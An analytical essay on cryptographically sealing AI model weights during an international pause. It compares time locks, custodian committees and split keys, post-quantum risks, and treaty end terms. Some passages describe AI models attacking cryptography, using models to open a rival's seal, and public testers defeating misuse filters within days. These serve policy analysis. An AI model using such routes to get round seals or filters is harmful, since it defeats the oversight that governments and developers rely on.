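NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which protects keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both rely on lattice problems, such as finding secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. Suppose the secrets are x = 3 and y = 5, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Then 2x + 7y = 7 and 4x + y = 0, and school algebra recovers x and y. If the two results are each off by one, at 8 and 16, the same algebra wrongly gives x = 4 and y = 0. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a practical way to find the right answer, even with a quantum computer.

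To save space, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which one row of coefficients determines many others. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results found by an internal version of its Claude model. Anthropic says the papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice schemes.

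The attack exploits the structure. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, its running time grows like n raised to a multiple of log n. This is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected, so making the components larger would add much less security than they thought.

The attack is useless at the sizes people use. Both standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation but are still impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now.

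That advice suits a website, which can switch encryption later. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. A seal meant to last ten years should therefore not depend on structured lattices alone. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for their security. Unstructured schemes are less efficient, but that hardly matters for a single sealing key. At its highest security level, FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, needs about 22 kilobytes each for a public key and a lock, compared with about 1.6 kilobytes each for ML-KEM.

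### The assumptions behind each scheme

The following table lists what each part of a seal relies on, what a large quantum computer would do to it, and what the public knows after the disclosures of 2026.

| Part of the seal | What it relies on | Effect of a large quantum computer | Public evidence, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring puzzle or VDF modulo n | Factoring, and no shortcut for repeated squaring | Opens the puzzle early and allows false VDF proofs | No published break; the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap |
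| VDF in a class group | Difficulty of finding the group's size | Removes the delay and allows false proofs | No published break |
| tlock | Pairings on elliptic curves | Opens every file locked to the network | The NSA tells operators to look for pairings, without calling them weak |
| *Praxis* witness encryption | Elliptic curves and pairings | Opens the file without a witness | Same as for tlock |
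| Attested chip | The maker's signatures, usually on elliptic curves | Allows forged reports | No published break |
| ML-KEM lock | Structured lattices | No practical attack known | The companies say their private findings don't affect it; Anthropic's published attack is impractical |
| Hash chain | A hash function such as SHA-256 | No useful shortcut known | No published break |
| Encrypted weights | AES-256 | Cuts a key search to about 2^128 steps | A faster but impractical attack on a shortened version of AES-128 |
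| Secret sharing | No hardness assumption | None | Unaffected |

A weakness does more damage in some of these schemes than in others. No one can repair a tlock file that a thief has already copied. A committee or key service that still holds the sealing key can upgrade its connections and signatures during the pause, as a website would. Chips are harder to upgrade if their signing method is built into the hardware. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

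### Post-quantum committees

A committee is the easiest scheme to protect against quantum computers. If the developer splits the sealing key by Shamir's method and hands over the shares in person, and the holders keep them offline, the only encryption left to attack is AES-256.

If the developer has to send the shares over a network, it can encrypt each one to its holder's ML-KEM public key. The largest version, ML-KEM-1024, is on the NSA's approved list, according to Stern (2026). The encrypted shares for 20 holders would take up about 32 kilobytes, and a laptop could make them in well under a second. Each holder would publish its share on the release date. Suitable software exists, but the holders would have to store a share or a private key for every seal, and an eavesdropper could record the encrypted shares and decrypt them if someone later broke ML-KEM.

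A post-quantum tlock, in which one public key covers every future date, is harder to build. It would need identity-based encryption from lattices. Ducas, Lyubashevsky and Prest designed such a scheme in 2014, with keys and ciphertexts of two to four kilobytes and operations that take about a millisecond. However, a single authority holds the scheme's master secret. To issue a key, the authority must draw random numbers from a carefully shaped distribution, and there appears to be no practical published way for a committee to do this jointly.

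Post-quantum threshold signatures are further along. Threshold Raccoon, a lattice scheme from 2024, lets up to 1,024 people jointly produce a signature of about 13 kilobytes, with about 40 kilobytes of communication per person. A committee could use it to sign a release order that a chip or key service checks. However, the scheme doesn't replace tlock, because the signature can't serve as a decryption key.

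### Post-quantum delays and conditions

In 2023 Lai and Malavolta tried to base the delay itself on lattices. They applied a standard lattice-based hash function repeatedly and assumed that parallel hardware could not speed this up. Peikert and Tang disproved the assumption the following year. The number of successive steps in their attack grows roughly with the logarithm of the intended delay, so even a very long delay would provide almost no protection.

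In Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang's 2024 time-lock puzzle, the delay can come from any function that must be computed in successive steps, such as repeated hashing. Lattices only hide the secret until someone has completed those steps. The puzzle provides a version of the scrambled programs that Bitansky and colleagues needed, without the impractical obfuscation. The creator's work grows with the square root of the delay, so a puzzle with 10^15 steps would take about 32 million units of work to make. After a one-time public preparation, the work grows only with the logarithm of the delay. But each unit involves a lot of lattice arithmetic, and nobody appears to have implemented the puzzle or published concrete sizes for it.

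The simpler hash-chain puzzle is usable now. A developer with 100,000 processors could make a two-year chain in about ten and a half minutes, and the puzzle would be 3.2 megabytes. Chung, Fehr and colleagues proved in 2021 that even a quantum computer can't produce a chain in fewer successive steps than its length, assuming an ideal hash function. Anyone who kept the last starting value would still have a shortcut, so each party should add its own layer, as with squaring puzzles.

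A hash chain's output can't be checked quickly the way a VDF's can. General-purpose proof systems can add a quick check, and some rely only on hash functions. Solberg reported that proving BLAKE3 takes 2.8 microseconds per step, so a solver doing ten million hashes a second would need about 28 GPUs to generate proofs at the same rate. For a single seal, running three solvers in different places and comparing their results every day would be cheaper.

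Witness encryption has no usable post-quantum version. In 2022 researchers built schemes from a new lattice assumption called evasive learning with errors, but cryptographers have since found counterexamples to some forms of it. A program on an attested chip can already check a release order signed with a post-quantum scheme, such as ML-DSA or a hash-based one. The chip's maker would also have to use post-quantum signatures for the attestation reports, or an attacker with a quantum computer could forge them.

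### Two locks on one key

CIRG encourages people to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. A developer can do this by splitting the sealing key K into two shares, with K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, and protecting each share with a different scheme, so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 10% chance of failing during the pause, and the failures were independent, the chance of an early opening would be 1%.

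The extra size is trivial for a sealed model. FrodoKEM could protect K₁, and Classic McEliece, which relies on error-correcting codes and descends from a 1978 design, could protect K₂. Classic McEliece's public keys exceed a megabyte at its highest security level, which discourages websites from using it, but its ciphertext is only about 200 bytes.

The two methods must not share a weakness. One quantum computer could open both a squaring puzzle holding K₁ and a tlock ciphertext holding K₂, so a squaring puzzle and a hash chain would be a better pair. A solver could run them at the same time, and the seal would open when the slower one finished. Even if a quantum computer solved the squaring puzzle immediately, the hash chain would still delay the opening.

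Cryptographers disagree about whether an elliptic-curve layer is still worth adding to a post-quantum scheme. Bernstein (2026) estimates that the layer would greatly reduce the number of signature keys that attackers could break, even years after the first quantum attack. This is a good argument for a system with millions of keys, but a weaker one for a seal, because the key to a frontier model would be one of the first targets for anyone with a quantum computer. The layer would still help if somebody found a non-quantum attack on the post-quantum scheme.

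Splitting the key also raises the risk of permanent loss, though only slightly if each committee member stores two private keys together. The risk is larger if the halves depend on separate institutions.

### Old assumptions can fall quickly

In October 2026, AI systems helped overturn three assumptions that theoretical computer scientists had relied on for decades. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation.

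Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the other two hypotheses in a paper that month, simplifying and strengthening a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM hypothesis was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but the new method takes about n^1.9992. The exponent for finding the shortest paths between every pair of points in a network fell from 3 to 2.9995.

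The main schemes for sealing a model don't rely on any of these assumptions, and the improvements can be tiny in practice. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1% of the work. But CIRG mentions that researchers have already used OpenAI's refutation to design slightly subexponential, non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. A result about a problem can therefore weaken the case for a scheme's security even if the scheme's designers never relied on that problem.

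These refutations also make a long record of failed attacks less reassuring, because until recently all the attackers were human. A problem deserves more trust if the strongest AI models have also made a serious attempt to solve it and failed. CIRG urges AI developers to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent. The parties to a pause would need that information to choose a lock.

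### Models that could open the seal

A pause might stop companies from training more capable models while letting them run the ones they have. A developer might then use those models to look for a way to open a rival's seal, or its own if it regretted the agreement.

AI models can already do this kind of work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST had advanced HAWK to the third round of a selection process only that May, and that the model did most of the research, with people providing direction, computing power and verification. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. NIST had not yet standardised the scheme, so the designers, unlike the owner of a sealed file, still had time to change it.

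The parties could forbid such research during the pause. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work. Schneier, in the passage Tsai quotes, expects that restraint by one company would help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. A pause that also covered those models would make the seal last longer, because nobody would be training models better able to break it. Once the pause ended, new models could be used to attack any stolen copies that were still sealed.

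Before sealing the weights, the parties could have the strongest available models attack the proposed encryption scheme for several months. This might expose a weakness while they could still replace the scheme. The test would be less informative if the sealed model were much better at mathematics than the models that attacked the scheme.

Symmetric encryption partly addresses the risk because it has held up better than public-key encryption. Public-key schemes need a mathematical structure that connects the public key to the private one, and attackers can study that structure. A symmetric cipher doesn't need this structure and can simply mix the data thoroughly. AES has been a standard since 2001, and the best published attack that recovers a single random AES-256 key still takes more than 2^254 operations, compared with 2^256 to try every key.

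Claude Mythos Preview also attacked a shortened version of AES-128, with seven of the usual ten rounds of mixing. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model's method was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on that version. AES-256 has fourteen rounds. The attack also needs the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 blocks of data chosen by the attacker. A two-terabyte model contains only about 2^37 blocks, and nobody has the key to encrypt more blocks after the model is sealed.

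This record supports trusting the encryption of the weights, but an attacker can target the lock instead of AES. A squaring puzzle, tlock or *Praxis* would expose the sealing key if the mathematics behind it were broken. Only a lock made from secret sharing or hash functions, such as a committee with hand-delivered shares or a hash chain, avoids public-key mathematics.

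## Whether a seal can enforce the end of a pause

A pause agreement sets the terms on which a developer may use its model again. A seal is meant to enforce those terms even after somebody stops wanting to keep them. The argument that a seal can do this has five premises.

1. The sealed copy is the only usable copy of the model.
2. Nobody can open the seal early.
3. Nobody can cheaply build an equivalent model.
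4. The event that releases the key matches the end terms.
5. The parties will still want those terms when the event comes.

If all five conditions hold, nobody can run the model before the pause ends, and the owner gets it back afterwards, provided the key survives. A hidden copy, an early opening or a cheap replacement model can let someone get round the seal. If the release event is wrong or the parties have changed their minds, the seal may work as designed and still enforce something nobody wants.

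### Getting round the seal

A developer can't send any message that proves it kept no other copy, so the other parties have to rely on inspectors and insiders. The most detailed plan for both comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and void any contract terms that stop them from reporting violations. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone leaving in the meantime. These measures would make it riskier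 to keep a hidden copy, but they wouldn't catch one taken out of the building before the agreement began.

Faster chips, colluding key holders or a failed hardness assumption could each open a seal early. The parties can reduce this risk by requiring an attacker to defeat two unrelated locks, but nobody can measure the reduction in advance.

A developer that still has its data, code and staff could also retrain the model. Suppose the sealed model took 10^27 arithmetic operations to train. With 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, the developer could repeat the training in about 116 days. If it openly abandoned the pause, it could therefore have a replacement within four months without unsealing the original.

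Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the same chips would need only 13 days after two years. Other companies may catch up in less than two years. In the statement that StanislavKrym reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

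A pause would restrict training too. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s working at the speed above would need about 2,000 years to repeat the run. But if the research restrictions failed and the computation needed to train an equally capable model kept falling threefold a year, a training run within the legal limit could match the sealed model after a little over six years.

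The seal therefore depends on chip monitoring, but it could also supplement it. Scher and colleagues concentrate on preventing training and acknowledge that if a model is already dangerous to run, governments would also need to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. A seal could be one of those measures for a model that nobody needs to run during the pause.

### How proposals would end a pause

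A seal can check a date or a signature, so its release condition can match the terms for ending a pause only if the parties can express those terms as a date or a signature. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how a pause might end and found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed lists criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Their termination provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single country.

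Finke grades possible terms for ending a pause on criteria that include accuracy (how well they track whether the danger has passed) and verifiability (how clearly everyone can tell they have been met). The table gives some of his grades and adds what a seal would have to check.

| End term | Accuracy | Verifiability | What a seal would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | A date |
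| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | One party's signed notice |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | A signed incident report |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A signed declaration that the project exists |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Signatures from an expert council |

A date is the only one of these conditions that needs no one to judge whether it has been met, but Finke grades its accuracy as low. The only condition he grades high is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. For that condition, the seal would only check that the experts had signed, and the experts would have to judge whether there had been enough progress. Finke also expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition the parties choose, whether or not the danger has passed. Someone who wanted the pause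 to continue could cause AI incidents on purpose.

His own recommendation combines a fixed date with a decision by the parties. The restrictions would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and be accepted by the parties. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the restrictions by two years or end them. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

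This plan is awkward to put into a seal, partly because the developer would seal its model at the start, before the new organisation had a signature key. The seal could instead accept any key that, say, five of seven founding governments had later endorsed. If custodians held shares of the sealing key, they could pass those shares to the organisation. Finke also envisages raising the limit on training in steps, but a key opens the whole model at once. Only a program on a protected chip could allow a little use at first and more later.

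The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of success. They would also want strong controls on misuse, a cautious, globally monitored development project, and agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence. Amendments would need consensus on an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. The rule was stricter in an earlier version, where *Article XIV* allowed an amendment to the treaty's main text only if every member country accepted it.

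Critics of the draft say it has no real exit plan, partly because its limits on research would slow the alignment work that must succeed before the pause can end. Its defenders answer that people who know more should decide on the exit later, once developers can produce credible evidence of safety. If the defenders are right, nobody can write a good technical test for release today, so a seal would have to specify who decides.

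A third proposal is to develop tools now and decide later whether to use them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Sealing could be one of those tools, but someone would still have to write the terms for ending a pause.

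### Two holds from November 2026

Anthropic's two recent measures show what end terms look like in practice. They don't amount to a pause on AI development, which Amodei (2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. There is also no sign that Anthropic sealed weights for either measure.

Under one fixed-length measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. A time lock could enforce this wait, but it would block every use of the model, including the safety tests that make the wait worthwhile. A protected chip could allow some jobs and refuse others, but its program would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and the same question about training code could be part of either.

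Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen considerably. A developer that had set its model to unlock on day 60 couldn't comply if the agency extended the wait to day 120, unless somebody else controlled part of the key.

Critics mostly object that the waits are too short, and a seal would make them more reliable but not longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to uncontrollable AI, the 14-day waits would add only 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that if the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly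 all office work by about four weeks.

Anthropic's other measure, a pause in the general release of new frontier models, ends when a condition is met. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which are filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. If it also signed the release order for a seal, the seal would add nothing, because the company could sign whenever it liked.

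If outsiders signed instead, they would need a standard, and a lot would depend on how they tested it. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system protected by filters produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The filters could have passed or failed depending on who was allowed to try and for how long, so whoever designed the test would largely decide when the model opened.

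Engineers improve a filter partly by studying what the model does with dangerous requests, and they can't do that while the model is sealed. If the conditions for ending the pause require better knowledge of the sealed model, the seal may prevent the parties from ever meeting them. The parties could seal the model only against release and allow tests on protected chips, or they could set conditions that researchers can meet by studying weaker models.

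### A release nobody can stop

Even well-chosen terms may no longer suit the parties by the time they apply. The Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which was to last 15 years, in July 1991 and ceased to exist that December. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it, partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

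Companies can change their commitments faster. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, questioned whether it made sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

Defenders of a seal can say that this is why the parties need one, since it stops a party from acting on a change of mind. But it also stops parties from acting on what they have learned, such as that the danger is worse than they thought, and a pure time lock handles that case particularly badly.

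Suppose the parties lock a model until 1 January 2029, then vote unanimously in December 2028 to extend the pause by two years. The vote cannot stop the key from becoming available in January, and a second lock would protect only the copies that the parties guard. If the developer kept a copy under the original lock, the extension depends entirely on the developer's promise not to use it, as it would have without a seal.

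The guarantee also affects negotiations before the date. Anyone who wants the model open can simply wait, so they have little reason to bargain over an extension. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term pause to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up. With a time lock on their best model, they would know when they could start using it.

If release needs a fresh signature, the advantage shifts to whoever wants the model kept sealed. The parties can extend the pause by doing nothing, but a few signers can extend it forever by refusing to sign. So the most important choice in designing a seal may be what happens when the parties fail to agree.

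### Splitting the key between a date and a committee

The parties can combine a guaranteed minimum delay with a later decision by splitting the sealing key into two halves.

1. They generate a random sealing key K and a random number K₁ of the same length, and compute K₂ = K ⊕ K₁. With only four bits, if K is 1011 and K₁ is 0110, then K₂ is 1101.
2. They time-lock K₁ until the earliest date on which the pause could end.
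3. They divide K₂ among seven custodians so that any five can recover it.
4. They erase K, K₁ and K₂.

Once the date arrives, anyone with the lock can recover K₁, and any five custodians can then supply K₂ to complete the key. The table shows who can do what if the drand network, with 20 operators and a threshold of 11, provides the time lock.

| Aim | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Open the model before the date | Five custodians and eleven drand operators |
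| Open it after the date | Five custodians |
| Extend the pause | Three custodians, by withholding their shares |
| Keep it shut permanently | Three custodians, by destroying their shares, or ten drand operators, by destroying theirs before the date |

Five custodians acting alone can't open the model early, and drand's operators can't open it at all. The parties can extend the pause as often as they like. The drawback is that three custodians can make the pause permanent.

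The allocation of seats matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the United States and China each choose three custodians and a neutral country chooses one. Either power can then veto release, as in the executive council in the MIRI draft. Neither can open the model without the other's help, because its three custodians and the neutral one make only four of the five needed. If each power chooses two and neutral countries choose three, neither power can block release alone, but either can open the model with all the neutral votes.

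The parties could prevent an endless extension by also time-locking a copy of K₂ to a later date. For Finke's timetable, they could lock K₁ to the end of year five and the copy of K₂ to the end of year seven. Nobody could open the model in the first five years. During the next two years, five custodians could open it. After that, anyone with the file and the locks could open it, even if the custodians objected. This would protect the owner against obstruction and lost shares, but it would bring back a release that nobody could stop, at the end of year seven instead of year five.

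An emergency requires the opposite change, which is to let the custodians open the model early. As described so far, even all seven together couldn't open it before the first date. The parties could allow this by also dividing K₁ among the same custodians so that any six could recover it. Any six could then open the model at any time, and any two could block them by refusing. The date would no longer protect the model if six custodians were corrupt. If each had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least six were would be about one in ten million, though custodians who answer to the same governments are hardly independent.

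### Six cases

The following table compares the main designs. The condition in the fourth column is a release order that enough named parties have signed, which a witness encryption scheme or a protected chip could check. The split key is the basic version, without extra copies of either half.

| Case | Puzzle | Committee release on a date | Signed condition | Split key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week hold | Opens two days early if a solver is 20% faster than planned | Opens on time | Adds a decision the hold doesn't need | Opens on time if five custodians act promptly |
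| Ten-year treaty | Opening date almost impossible to predict | The network must stay open and honest for ten years | Signers must keep their keys safe for ten years | Both the network and five custodians must last |
| Vote to extend | Can't extend | Can't extend unless operators refuse to sign | Extends if the signers withhold the order | Extends if three custodians withhold their shares |
| One party defects | It can race to solve the puzzle with better chips | Stays shut until the date unless it controls enough operators | Stays shut unless it controls enough signers | Stays shut unless it controls five custodians, even after the date |
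| The custodian collapses | No effect, because anyone can solve the puzzle | Model lost if the operators delete their shares | Model lost if too few signers remain | Survives the loss of two custodians, but not of the network before the date |
| Emergency need | Can't open early unless someone kept the trapdoor | Opens if enough operators sign early | Opens if enough signers agree | Can't open early without the network's help |

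For a two-week hold on all use of a model, a dated release is the obvious choice because nobody needs to vote and there is little time for the network to shut down or the cryptography to fail. Over ten years, every design depends on something that may not last. A committee with hand-delivered shares looks safest because its members can replace one another and the encryption needs no public-key mathematics, but it would leave the whole decision to those members.

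A time-lock puzzle can be opened without anyone's cooperation, so it works best if the custodians collapse and badly in most other cases. It would work better as a backup for a committee's half of the key than as the main lock.

Defection and emergency are the hardest to reconcile, because a government that wants to leave a pause will usually say that it faces an emergency. Arms control treaties commonly let each country judge for itself whether it does. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, allows a country to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, citing what it saw as hostile American policy, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. Under a seal with an emergency threshold, a country could not release its model merely by declaring an emergency.

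That would be a serious sacrifice. A country under cyberattack might need its best model within hours, and a rival's custodians could refuse to release it. Finke argues that countries are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs. They might also refuse to seal the model, or keep a hidden copy for emergencies. A design with no emergency route could therefore weaken the premise that no other copy exists.

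A seal has a clearer benefit when a country withdraws. The MIRI draft would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, which could happen peacefully only if the country cooperated. Its sealed model would stay shut even if it stopped cooperating on the first day, because the other custodians would still hold their shares. Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions of the same idea, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Unlike a seal, those controls would also prevent a departing country from training a replacement.

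### Where the trust goes

The strongest reason to doubt that a seal enforces anything is that every design depends on people. Someone chooses the length of a puzzle, operates the network that signs dates, writes the program on a protected chip or decides whether to release a share of the key. When the terms for ending the pause involve safety, someone also has to judge whether the model is safe. A seal can require five signatures, but it can't ensure that the signers are right, honest or free from pressure.

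An official regulator would not remove the problem either. Amodei proposes letting the government block dangerous training and releases through a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given how little anyone knows about measuring the risks. A seal that required the regulator's signature to open would enforce those judgement calls even when they were wrong.

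This objection is correct about the terms for ending a pause. Encryption can't settle whether the danger has passed, and parties who disagree about that will have the same argument with or without a seal. If the developer alone signs the release order, the seal is little more than a public promise.

But it matters who is trusted. Without a seal, a developer's executives can start the model on any day of the pause, whereas a split key means they need five custodians to cooperate, some of whom answer to governments that would lose by an early release. Finke distinguishes agreements that countries obey mainly to protect their reputations from a more favourable arrangement in which they hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. A jointly sealed model would apply the second arrangement on a small scale, to one model instead of all the chips.

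A split key would also make it harder to change the terms quietly. A company can rewrite its own policy in a meeting. Anthropic announced the change to its 2023 pledge, but it didn't need anyone's permission to make it. A seal couldn't have enforced that pledge, because it concerned training new models. For weights that already exist, though, anyone who wanted different terms would have to persuade people who had reasons to refuse. Five custodians could still combine their shares in secret, but all of them would have to keep the secret. If they came from rival countries, at least one government would probably gain more by exposing the plan than by joining it.
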